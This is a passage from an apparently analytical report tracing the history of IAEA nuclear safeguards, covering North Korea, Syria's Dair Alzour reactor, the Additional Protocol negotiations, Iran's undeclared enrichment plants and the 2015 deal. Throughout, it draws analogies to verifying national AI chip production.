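Inspectors returned in 2007 under a later deal to monitor another shutdown, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. In November 2010 it showed a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon to a group of American visitors that included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Their hosts said that the hall held about 2,000 centrifuges and that work on it had started in April 2009. The hall was in a building that had been part of the fuel fabrication plant, and satellites had not revealed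 what was going on under the existing roof.

In North Korea, the IAEA now relies on satellite images and published material. In June 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that a new building at Yongbyon resembled an enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Analysts at CSIS, an American think tank, dated the start of construction to mid-December 2024 and found the exterior largely complete by early June 2025.

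North Korea itself confirmed what was inside. State media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, visiting an enrichment plant in June 2026 but did not say where it was. The IAEA matched the photographs to the new building. They showed centrifuges on both floors, linked in groups called cascades, and the agency calculated that the building could hold up to 28 cascades. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reports that the agency also saw signs that an annex at Kangson had been operating since January.

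Construction has continued at Yongbyon, where workers began an extension to the older enrichment plant in mid-September and had finished the outside by late October, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Images can also reveal activity that has outward signs. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) used steam from a heating plant as one sign that North Korea was reprocessing fuel again, and estimated that it had separated 4 to 6 kg of plutonium. That estimate relies on assumptions about how the reactor had run, and nobody outside North Korea has measured the plutonium.

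### Syria: a reactor without a special inspection

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States said the following year that the building had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, denied this and cleared the site. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria then refused to let them return or visit other sites they had asked to see.

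In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The IAEA Board's resolution of 9 June, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), found Syria in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council, which took no action. The resolution also recorded that Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, regretted that governments had not passed on their information in time and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts.

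Amano reported the finding without requesting a special inspection. In remarks quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, he said the agency had given Syria "ample time" to cooperate and, although Syria had not done so, had enough information to draw a conclusion. He could do this because a state must give the IAEA the design of any reactor it builds, so evidence of a reactor that Syria had never reported was enough to establish a breach. In North Korea, the agency could not say what was missing, and the breach it found was the refusal of access.

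A formal request would probably have led to another refusal and a referral to the Security Council, which the Board could make anyway. But without one, Syria never faced a specific, formal demand to open the related sites, even though inspectors had not found the many tonnes of fuel that a reactor close to completion would have needed.

In 2024, shortly before rebels overthrew it, President Bashar al-Assad's government let inspectors take samples at three related sites, and the samples contained processed uranium. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the fuel itself was in a store known as "Site 99", which Israel had been watching and whose entrances it bombed after Assad fell. When American officials raised the site with Syria's new government, Syrian officials said they had not known it held nuclear material. Syria reported the store to the IAEA in July 2026.

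Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Excavation at Dair Alzour also uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor. The EU (2026) said the IAEA had confirmed a design similar to the one at Yongbyon, and on 9 September the Board declared that Syria was no longer in non-compliance.

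The 2011 conclusion was right, but the fuel did not come under safeguards until 19 years after the bombing. The reactor's purpose is still uncertain. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspections director, told Zappei (*Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*, 2026) that there was no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme and that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea.

### Proof without the power to enter

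North Korea could dismiss satellite photographs as espionage, but the americium came from its own glove boxes. When a state's declaration conflicts with evidence the state itself supplied, inspectors can show that the declaration is false before they know what is missing or where it is.

Chip records could produce a similar mismatch. Suppose a country reports making 100,000 AI processors, but its packaging plants have received enough high-bandwidth memory for 150,000. Inspectors would know the rough size of the gap, which Blix could not learn from the isotope ratios. They would still need to visit the plants to find out whether the extra memory was in hidden processors, in a warehouse or only in faulty records. A government hiding processors could move them before the visit, much as North Korea unloaded its reactor before inspectors could choose which fuel rods to test.

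Inspectors have little to threaten such a government with. In June 1994 the IAEA's Board suspended about $250,000 a year in technical aid to North Korea, the penalty within its own power, and North Korea responded by withdrawing from the agency. Only the Security Council could impose anything stronger, and the United States was struggling to draft sanctions that China and Japan would accept.

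## 1993 to 1997: how the Additional Protocol widened inspectors' rights

In North Korea, the IAEA had shown that a declaration was false but was unable to get into the places where it might have learned why. In December 1993 it began Programme 93+2, a review of the whole safeguards system with a two-year timetable. The most important result was the Additional Protocol, a model text that the Board of Governors approved on 15 May 1997. Each state decides whether to sign it.

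### What the IAEA could do without a new treaty

By June 1995 the agency's staff had divided their proposals into two parts (Mayhew, 2022, *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*). Part 1 held the measures that existing agreements allowed, such as wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material in plants that inspectors already visited. The staff began these at once. The Board also asked states to hand over the designs of new plants early enough for inspectors to follow the construction (Hirsch, 2004, *The IAEA Additional Protocol*). This narrowed one of the gaps that Iraq had used.

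Part 2 contained the measures that the staff believed needed new legal authority. Most of them concerned either sites without nuclear material, such as workshops making centrifuge parts, or information about research and trade that states had never had to report.

It was debatable whether Part 2 needed new law. A staff paper of February 1995 set out two readings of the existing agreements. Under the broad reading, the IAEA had a duty to check that states had no undeclared material, so it also had whatever powers that duty required. Under the strict reading, a state had given up only the rights that its agreement spelled out. Spain leaned towards the broad reading and Egypt towards the strict one. The staff chose caution because each agreement was a contract with a particular state, which the agency could not interpret alone.

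In March 1995 the Board endorsed the aim of checking that declarations were complete as well as correct. It then set up a committee, which negotiated the protocol between July 1996 and April 1997. Rosenthal and colleagues think the decision to write a new instrument avoided a long and possibly fruitless dispute over the old ones. But a separate protocol also suggests, politically if not legally, that the IAEA lacks the powers it grants in any state that has not accepted it.

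### What a state has to declare

*1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (Centre for International Law, 1998) reproduces the version that 13 European Union states signed, which closely follows the model protocol. Article 2 lists what a state must declare beyond its ordinary nuclear accounts.

| Subject | What the state declares |
|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | A map, and the use of every building on the site |
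| Uranium and thorium at an early stage | Mines and their capacity, and stocks above 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium |
| Research without nuclear material | Location and general description, if the government funds, authorises or controls it |
| Manufacturing | The scale of operations wherever a company does work listed in Annex I |
| Exports | Type, quantity and destination of equipment listed in Annex II |
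| Plans | Nuclear fuel development over the next ten years |

The first declaration is due within 180 days and an update follows every May. Export reports come four times a year.

Under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe the buildings next to those inspectors visited at Tuwaitha, the uranium it had bought and mined, and the workshops that built its calutrons. It could have lied about all of them, though foreign suppliers' records might have contradicted it.

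Annex I lists 15 activities, including making centrifuge rotor tubes, assembling electromagnetic separators, producing reactor-grade graphite and building hot cells, the shielded rooms in which operators handle highly radioactive material. Mayhew quotes Richard Hooper, an IAEA official who explained to the negotiators that the staff had tried to find signs that would reveal every known way of obtaining nuclear material. An item was a strong sign if the process could not run without it, and a weak one if a state could manage without it. Beryllium metal was a weak sign and was removed before the list was final.

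Companies' worries about secrecy weakened the manufacturing entry. Earlier drafts called for each factory's annual production and capacity. The United States wanted both figures because a large gap between them could point to hidden work. Belgium and Brazil objected that production figures were commercially sensitive, and Germany argued that orders of magnitude would be enough. The final text requires only a "description of the scale of operations", which makes it harder to compare the number of rotor tubes a factory makes with the number that declared enrichment plants need.

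Annex II covers trade, where suppliers' silence had helped Iraq. Its list of equipment comes from the export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. According to Mayhew, the IAEA borrowed the list to avoid negotiating a new one. The exporter reports each sale, and the importing state must confirm delivery only if the IAEA asks.

Suppose one country reports selling 500 centrifuge rotor tubes to a company in a second country, and the second country's declaration mentions no centrifuges. The IAEA can ask the buyer's government about the shipment and expect an answer within 60 days. If the government denies receiving the tubes or cannot say where they went, inspectors have an inconsistency to investigate. The check fails if the seller's country has no Additional Protocol and does not report voluntarily, or if a smuggler handled the sale. It also misses most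 general-purpose goods, such as ordinary machine tools that can make centrifuge parts, because the list of exports that must be reported mainly covers items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work.

The Board can amend both annexes on the advice of an expert group, but it did not do so in the 25 years to 2022. A committee that met between 2005 and 2007 considered an update, among other ideas for strengthening safeguards, but could not agree on any recommendations. Nuclear technology changes slowly enough for a list from 1997 to remain useful, whereas an equivalent list of chipmaking tools would go out of date much sooner.

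### Where inspectors may go

Under Articles 4 and 5 of the Additional Protocol, inspectors' rights depend on the kind of place they want to see. People sometimes describe the protocol as a right to inspect anywhere at any time, but Hirsch rejects that description, and the text supports him. The protocol calls these visits "complementary access", a term the drafters chose because it sounded less hostile than "special inspection".

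| Place | Permitted reason for the visit | Minimum notice | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any building on a declared nuclear site | To make sure nothing undeclared is there | 24 hours, or two hours during another visit to the site | No exception |
| Declared mines, and stores of ore concentrate, exempted material or certain waste | To make sure nothing undeclared is there | 24 hours | No exception |
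| Decommissioned nuclear facility | To confirm that it is out of use | 24 hours, or two if it is on a site inspectors are already visiting | No exception |
| Declared factory or laboratory without nuclear material, away from a nuclear site | To resolve a question or inconsistency | 24 hours | The state must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
| Any other location the IAEA names | To resolve a question or inconsistency, starting with environmental samples | 24 hours | The state must try to offer a nearby place or other means |

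Inspectors' access rights differed by type of site because of a compromise. Japan, Brazil and several others wanted inspectors to visit only when they had a specific question to settle. Australia and Sweden thought that too narrow, and the United States insisted on largely unrestricted access at nuclear sites because of what Iraq had hidden beside its declared reactors. In the end, inspectors got broad rights at places with nuclear material, which governments already regulated closely, and weaker rights at private premises elsewhere. Even at nuclear sites, they must choose their visits selectively, because Article 4 forbids them to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", a phrase aimed at the routine of the older inspections.

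The notice periods had a similar history. IAEA staff first proposed no notice at all for a building on a site where inspectors were already working. They said it would be unreasonable for an inspector standing in a control room to wait 24 hours to see what was behind a door. Egypt and Syria wanted at least 48 hours for every location. The staff had given at most two hours' notice in field trials without difficulty, and two hours became the rule for such buildings, with less allowed in exceptional cases.

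A day's warning helps a cheat hide some things more than others. Staff could clear a few instruments out of a laboratory overnight, but they could hardly dismantle a hall of centrifuges, and uranium dust is very hard to remove completely.

Each request must be in writing and give the reason for the visit and the work inspectors plan to do. If they have a question about the declaration, the state gets a chance to answer it first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Visits take place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and its officials may accompany the inspectors as long as this does not slow the inspectors down.

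Article 6 limits what inspectors may do once inside. At a nuclear site they may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and attach seals. At mines and stores they may also measure the material and read records about it, and at a declared factory they may examine relevant production and shipping records. Article 6 gives them no right to interview scientists or remove documents, both of which mattered in Iraq. They can use other technical methods if the Board has agreed and the agency has consulted the state. The negotiators understood the Board's agreement to mean that it had reviewed a method without objection, so no single government could veto new equipment.

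### A location the state never declared

A secret plant would usually fall in the table's last row, where inspectors' rights are weakest. Those rights begin when inspectors have a question about the state's declaration. During the negotiations, South Korea proposed that inspectors should base such questions only on the state's own information and earlier visits. IAEA staff objected that this would rule out published sources, and no other country supported the idea. Inspectors can therefore base a question on a satellite photograph, a scientific paper or a tip from another government.

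If the state's answer does not satisfy the inspectors, they can ask to visit with 24 hours' notice. At first they may only collect samples of soil, water, air or dust for laboratory analysis. They may inspect the place by eye and with radiation detectors only if the results leave the question open. Anything beyond that needs the state's consent.

Sampling first makes sense at a plant that has processed uranium or plutonium, since traces remain for years. It works poorly at a workshop that has made centrifuge parts but never held nuclear material, because clean samples would reveal very little about what was made there. Inspectors could then examine the machines, but the owner would have had time to remove them while the inspectors waited for laboratory results.

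The state can also keep inspectors out of a location if it is "unable" to provide access, but it must then make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA without delay at an adjacent location or by other means. Mexico warned that "every reasonable effort", which also appears in the rules on private research, was imprecise and might create loopholes. The committee's chairman called it a very serious obligation. Hirsch reads "unable" as covering only cases where entry would conflict with a fundamental law of the state. He adds that a government might invoke privacy law for one property but would struggle to do so for every property around it, and that samples from a neighboring property may be good enough.

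That reading is reasonable, but no outside judge applies it when inspectors request access. If a government falsely claims that it cannot open a building, the IAEA is in the same position as it was in North Korea in 1993. It can still request a special inspection, since the protocol leaves that power intact, and the Board can refer the refusal to the Security Council.

Article 9 provides for wide-area environmental sampling, a different way to look for a plant whose location is unknown. Inspectors would collect samples of air, water, soil and vegetation, much as the IAEA had tested Iraq's rivers and lakes. Mexico called the idea excessive, and China questioned whether it would work, what it would cost and what secrets it might expose. European governments doubted its value where borders were close and rivers ran through several countries with nuclear industries. The committee kept it in the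 text but barred the IAEA from using it until the Board approves the method and its procedures, which the Board has not publicly done.

### Secrecy, cost and private companies

Article 7, which provides for managed access, was the main response to fears that inspections would expose secrets. Under managed access, the state and the IAEA agree on limits to what inspectors see. Hirsch gives the examples of a company covering its equipment or switching off its computer screens. A state can request managed access to protect commercial information, to meet safety and security rules, or to prevent the spread of knowledge that would help others build weapons. Germany pressed for the last of these grounds because it shared centrifuge technology with Britain and the Netherlands and wanted to keep the designs secret even from inspectors.

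The negotiators rejected some broader grounds for protecting information. Germany had also proposed protecting anything "classified", but the Netherlands replied that a state could then classify whatever it liked. The negotiators rejected "national security" for much the same reason. The state still decides which of its information is commercially sensitive, but the arrangements for protecting it must let inspectors credibly establish that nothing undeclared is present. Greece wanted the text to specify that the IAEA would judge what this required. The chairman thought saying so was unnecessary because everyone already understood it that way.

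Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the negotiating record on how a state and the IAEA would work out managed access when a site visit may come with as little as two hours' notice. A state can tell the IAEA in advance which places are sensitive. South Africa considered this impractical, but IAEA staff reported that it had worked easily in trials.

Companies had constitutional protections against searches, and Germany wanted the protocol to respect them throughout. IAEA staff answered that if reporting depended on national law, a state could pass laws that neutralised the protocol. Australia argued more broadly that countries should not join a treaty and then use their domestic circumstances as an excuse. The negotiators compromised by asking states to make "every reasonable effort" in the parts that reached furthest into private business. This weaker duty applies to reporting a private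 company's research on enrichment, reprocessing or certain nuclear waste. A state need not report a company's reactor design research at all if it involves neither the government nor nuclear material.

The IAEA must protect commercial secrets under rules that its Board reviews, and a state has three months to reject a proposed inspector without giving a reason. The US law implementing the protocol, as published by Counsel Stack, also generally denies inspectors access to companies' pricing, personnel, patent and research data unless the protocol requires it.

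The cost of the Additional Protocol depended partly on how much work it created for the IAEA. The Protocol's preamble commits the IAEA to keep its new activities to the minimum needed to make safeguards more effective and efficient. In 1996 the IAEA expected the extra cost to be temporary.

Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain, which all had large civilian nuclear industries, also resisted the protocol because they thought it unfair that it would not apply to their competitors in the United States. Hirsch credits President Bill Clinton with breaking the deadlock by promising that the United States would apply the measures as fully as its position as a nuclear-weapon state allowed. The promise did more to win support for the protocol than to help inspectors detect secret weapons work. The American version exempts anything of direct national security significance, and the government told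 the IAEA in 2002 that it would make "full and repeated use" of that exemption. The United States has also had nuclear weapons since 1945, so inspections there would not uncover a secret attempt to acquire them.

### From separate clues to a conclusion about a whole country

A declaration, an export report and a satellite image may each look harmless alone, so the IAEA combines everything it knows about a country in what it calls a state-level evaluation. Analysts work out the routes by which that country could get enough fissile material for a bomb. It might, for example, divert plutonium from a declared plant, or build a secret enrichment plant and feed it with undeclared uranium. For each route, the analysts ask what would have to exist and what signs it would leave.

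They then look for those signs in the state's declarations, inspection results, sample analyses, trade data, commercial satellite images, scientific publications and information from other governments. Suppose a country's mines can produce 200 tonnes of uranium a year, but its exports, fuel use and declared stocks account for only 150. The mines may be running below capacity. But if images also show a new chemical works nearby, and a supplier has reported selling equipment suited to converting uranium for enrichment, the IAEA has reason to ask questions and request a visit. The answers and any samples go back into the evaluation.

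For a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. To do so, the agency must have found no sign that declared material went missing and no sign of undeclared material or activities. It repeats the assessment every year.

"No sign" is a weaker standard than the conclusion's wording may suggest. During the negotiations, Germany objected that nobody could determine the absence of something. The staff replied that the agency claimed to do this only for a specific location, not for an entire country. The broader conclusion does cover an entire country, so it rests on the judgement that a hidden programme would probably have left some trace in the evidence. That judgement is less reliable when there is little evidence or when analysts overlook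 a possible route, as most analysts did with calutrons before 1991.

States have a practical reason to want the conclusion, because it allows the IAEA to cut back some routine inspections under what it calls integrated safeguards. For instance, the IAEA can check used reactor fuel less often, because the plutonium inside is of little use to a country without a secret reprocessing plant. By the end of 2024, it was applying integrated safeguards in 71 states.

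### Which states have accepted it

At the end of 2024, the IAEA applied comprehensive safeguards in 182 non-nuclear-weapon states, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, summarises the IAEA's conclusions for that year about the states with a protocol and those without.

| Status | States | The IAEA's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in force, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material was in peaceful use |
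| Protocol in force, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material was in peaceful use |
| No protocol in force | 31 | Declared material was in peaceful use |
| Outdated small quantities protocol | 15 | None |

A small quantities protocol is a separate arrangement that suspends most inspection rules for countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA decided in 2005 that the original version was a weakness in the system, and it no longer draws any conclusion about the 15 states that still use that version. Only one of them has an Additional Protocol.

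That leaves 45 states without an Additional Protocol in force. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, which counts slightly differently, puts the number at 47. Many are small countries with no nuclear industry, but the non-signatories included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Algeria signed in February 2018 but had still not brought its protocol into force almost seven years later, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

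Brazil has enriched uranium for years under ordinary safeguards. It opposes making the protocol a universal standard, arguing that a voluntary confidence-building step should not become a legal duty, as Hiroshima for Peace reports. South Africa, which once built nuclear weapons and gave them up, accepts that the protocol is voluntary but wants all states to join. A draft text at an NPT review conference described joining as each state's "sovereign decision". In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed letting only states that had signed the protocol import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes, which would have made joining much less voluntary.

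A country's refusal to sign the Additional Protocol is weak evidence that it has something to hide. Argentina and Brazil, for example, have not signed it, but they inspect each other's nuclear material through a joint agency.

### What the record shows

The protocol's clearest early result came from South Korea, where it took effect in February 2004. That August, as it submitted its first expanded declaration, the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had made about 0.2 grams, enriched to roughly 10% on average and 77% at most. South Korea also acknowledged that scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s. The government said the researchers had acted without its knowledge.

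South Korea should have reported this work under its older agreement, because it involved nuclear material. The protocol helped by also requiring South Korea to describe its research on laser enrichment and giving inspectors a right to visit the laboratory. The IAEA had already asked to see the laser facilities, and South Korea had refused before its protocol took effect. Once the protocol was in force, South Korea would have had to make a false declaration to keep the work secret, about a place that inspectors already suspected and could soon demand to enter.

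In November 2004 the Board expressed serious concern but did not report South Korea to the Security Council, noting that the quantities were small and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion for South Korea in 2008. The episode shows that the protocol can reveal small, old experiments when a government decides to cooperate, but a government determined to protect a weapons programme would be a much harder test.

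That test has hardly happened. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly identified a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant that a state built while its Additional Protocol was in force. The protocol may deserve some credit, since a government considering such a plant would have to hide it from more kinds of evidence than Iraq did. But the countries that built secret nuclear facilities were outside the protocol at the time. North Korea and Syria never had an Additional Protocol in force. Libya signed only after agreeing in December 2003 to give up a secret centrifuge programme. Iran applied the protocol for two periods but never ratified it.

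Most of the 137 states with protocols have shown no interest in a bomb, and many could not make fissile material if they tried. There may have been no secret plants to find in these states, so the absence of known violations would look much the same whether inspectors using the protocol would find nine secret plants in ten or only one in three. Any plant they missed would not appear in the record either. Governments also choose whether to join, and one that was planning a secret plant would have good reason to stay out.

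## 2002 to 2018: Iran's undeclared enrichment plants and the 2015 nuclear deal

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian exile group told reporters in Washington that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites, one near Natanz and one near Arak. Iran had concluded a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 1974 but had no Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors had worked in the country since the mid-1970s without visiting either site.

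### Who found Natanz first

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, took credit for revealing both projects. According to its *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), they had been secret until the group's press conference.

Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control researcher, argues in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) that US intelligence found Natanz before the exile group did. He cites the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported in December 2002 that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant there for about a year, based on satellite images and information about Iran's purchases. In mid-2002 the United States gave the IAEA the coordinates of both sites, and agency staff began studying commercial satellite photographs of them. The exile group mistakenly described Natanz as a fuel production plant. Lewis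 (2007) credits Corey Hinderstein, an analyst at the Institute for Science and International Security, with first publicly identifying it as a centrifuge plant in December 2002.

Lewis suspects that someone leaked the American findings to the exiles. The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* reports that many people believe the exiles' evidence came from Israeli intelligence. Most of these accounts rely on unnamed officials, and intelligence agencies have a reason to claim they already knew. But ElBaradei confirmed in December 2002 that the IAEA had received the information about six months earlier, before the press conference.

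The publicity still mattered, because it let ElBaradei raise the issue openly. In September 2002 he asked Iran's vice president whether the country was building the plants the media had described. Iran agreed to a visit, which took place in February 2003. At Natanz, Iran was finishing a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and building a commercial plant for more than 50,000. Iran also confirmed that it was building a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium and so produce plutonium without enrichment.

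Iran had kept the Natanz enrichment plant secret, but it had not yet missed the deadline for reporting it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) explains that Iran was still under the old rule, which required it to report a new facility no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The rules did not require Iran to report heavy-water plants or workshops that made centrifuge parts. The first breach that inspectors established was that Iran had imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds in 1991 without telling the agency. Iran admitted this only after the supplier had confirmed the shipment.

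### Uranium particles at Kalaye Electric

Iran said at first that it had developed its centrifuges from published information and computer simulations, without using uranium. The IAEA's centrifuge experts recognised the machines at Natanz as an early European design. They judged that Iran could not have got so far without testing them on uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The cylinders of this gas imported in 1991 were also missing 1.9 kg, which Iran blamed on leaking valves and summer heat.

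The obvious place to look for evidence of tests was the Kalaye Electric Company, a Tehran workshop where Iran admitted it had made centrifuge parts. Iran at first refused to let inspectors visit or take samples, saying that only an Additional Protocol would oblige it to agree. It opened part of the workshop in March 2003 and all of it in May, but did not allow sampling until August. By then, according to the IAEA's August report, there had been "considerable modification of the premises". Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory. The IAEA warned that the work might make its samples less reliable.

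Laboratories still found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium in the samples that matched nothing Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with the missing gas and, as the IAEA reported in November, that it had told the story about leaking valves to hide this. It also admitted that the centrifuge programme had begun in 1985, twelve years earlier than it had first said.

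The highly enriched particles raised a more serious question, because Iran said it had never enriched uranium above 1.2%. Inspectors had also found such particles at Natanz before Iran put any uranium into the plant. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. To test this explanation, inspectors took separate samples from imported and Iranian-made parts, asked for a list of the suspect batches and sought help from the countries the parts had passed through. If the contamination came from abroad, the particles should match those found where the parts had been before.

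Pakistan cooperated, and the match was fairly good. *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* said the results tended to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles. That November, the IAEA was still trying to trace the rest, as well as the low-enriched particles (IAEA, 2005). Particle analysis had disproved Iran's claim that it had never tested centrifuges with uranium, but largely supported its claim that it had not made the highly enriched uranium.

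Iran had also hidden nuclear material through false accounting. In 1998 it reported losing 13.1 kg of depleted uranium dioxide during fuel experiments, but it had irradiated about half of this in a research reactor and separated a small amount of plutonium from some of the irradiated material. It had used some of the rest to make another uranium compound, and denied doing so until the compound turned up in waste samples. A fab could similarly hide working chips by writing them off as scrap, but this would leave no comparable residue for a laboratory to find.

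By November 2003 the IAEA had established that Iran had repeatedly concealed nuclear work over many years, but it had no evidence at that point that the work was part of a weapons programme.

### The voluntary protocol, 2003 to 2006

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and agreed to apply it before ratification. This was part of a bargain with Britain, France and Germany, in which Iran also suspended enrichment and the IAEA's Board held off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Inspectors could then use the protocol's wider rights in Iran, including at centrifuge workshops.

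In September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also asked for interviews, purchasing records and access to certain military workshops, which went beyond what the protocol provided. Iran had no legal duty to grant these requests, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Iran's Nuclear Program*. When the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, Iran stopped applying the protocol.

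This considerably reduced what inspectors knew. In 2009 they could confirm that there was no sign of reprocessing at two facilities they had visited, but they could not say whether there was any elsewhere in the country. They had also lost regular access to the workshops that made centrifuges, and those workshops could have been equipping a plant the inspectors did not know about.

### Fordow and the rule on reporting new plants

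The deadline for reporting a new plant is in Code 3.1 of the "subsidiary arrangements", the detailed rules attached to a safeguards agreement. The original version set the 180-day deadline. In 1992, after Iraq, the Board asked states to accept a modified version, which requires them to report a plant as soon as they decide to build it or authorise construction, and to send more details as the design develops. Iran accepted this version only in February 2003, after Natanz had become public. In March 2007 it announced that it would go back to the original.

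On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the plant publicly, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. The site, Fordow, was about 20 km north of Qom. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* reports that, according to the United States, the plant was in tunnels on a Revolutionary Guard base. Iran said it wanted a plant that could keep working if Natanz was bombed.

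Iran reported Fordow early under the original rule, since no nuclear material had reached the plant, but about two years late under the modified rule, or later still if it had decided to build the plant earlier than it said. The dispute was therefore about whether Iran could drop the modified rule on its own and when it had decided to build the plant.

Iran's safeguards agreement allows changes to the subsidiary arrangements "by agreement between" Iran and the IAEA, and has no provision for Iran to change them alone. In *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, Acton (2009) concluded that Iran had broken a binding commitment. The legal scholar Daniel Joyner replied that subsidiary arrangements might have no legal force (Arms Control Wonk, *Acton vs Joyner*, 2010). Earlier, when Iran withheld information on two reactors, the IAEA's legal adviser called this inconsistent with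 the arrangements but found it "difficult to conclude" that it breached the safeguards agreement itself (IAEA, *Statement by the Legal Adviser*, 2009).

Iran said it decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, a few months after it had abandoned the modified rule. A senior American official, quoted in Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009), said construction had begun earlier, when Iran still accepted the rule. Satellite images showed building work from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told the IAEA that design work on the plant had started in 2006. But the early digging did not prove an early plan to enrich uranium, because Iran said the tunnels had been one of several general emergency centres before its atomic energy organisation took them over. Inspectors asked for the original drawings and for meetings with the designers,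 but by late 2015 Iran had not supplied all the information they wanted about its decision.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) concluded that Iran had reported the plant too late even by Iran's own account, so it did not have to settle the argument over dates. The Board agreed that November but made no formal finding of non-compliance. In 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified rule (report circulated by the United Nations, 2011), but Iran did not resume applying it until January 2016. A chip agreement could avoid part of this dispute by putting the deadline for reporting a new fab in its main text.

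### How small an enrichment plant can be

Inspectors who visited Fordow in October 2009 found pipes and other equipment but no centrifuges. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades, around 6% of the number planned for the commercial plant at Natanz. By November 2012 Iran had filled it with 2,784 centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities*.

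Iran Watch points out that 3,000 centrifuges are too few to fuel a power reactor. A bomb takes much less enrichment work. A large power reactor needs roughly 100,000 separative work units, the measure of that work, each year. Fordow's 3,000 early-model centrifuges would produce about 2,400 a year if each produced 0.8.

| Task | Separative work needed | Time at Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| A year's fuel for a large power reactor | About 100,000 units | About 40 years |
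| One significant quantity at 90%, from natural uranium | About 5,400 units | Just over 2 years |
| The same, from uranium already enriched to 3.5% | About 1,500 units | About 8 months |

The last figure is low because most of the work of enriching uranium goes into the first few per cent. By late October 2009 Natanz had produced about 1,760 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, in principle enough feed for Fordow to make the material for one bomb. But the IAEA monitored that stock with seals and cameras, so Iran could hardly have removed it unnoticed.

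### What the 2015 deal added

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. In return for sanctions relief, Iran would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz for ten years. For 15 years it would also keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67%, and would not enrich uranium at Fordow. Iran again applied the Additional Protocol, without ratifying it, and the modified Code 3.1.

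The deal also extended monitoring to steps that ordinary safeguards barely touch.

| Subject | New arrangement | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and mills | The IAEA tracks all ore concentrate to the conversion plant | 25 years |
| Centrifuge production | The IAEA counts key parts and watches the machines that make them | 20 years |
| Access disputes | A decision procedure with a limit of 24 days | 15 years |
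| Nuclear-related imports | Iran buys only through an approved channel | 10 years |

The centrifuge terms focused on rotor tubes, the thin-walled cylinders that spin inside the machines, and bellows, the flexible joints in some rotors. Iran had to list every rotor tube and bellows it owned, including those in installed centrifuges, and inspectors could count and number them. It also had to declare the specialised machines that shape these parts and allow continuous monitoring of them. The IAEA had four cameras at one workshop in Karaj. Inspectors could then compare the number of rotors made with the number installed, stored or broken, much as they had long compared the uranium entering a plant with the uranium leaving it.

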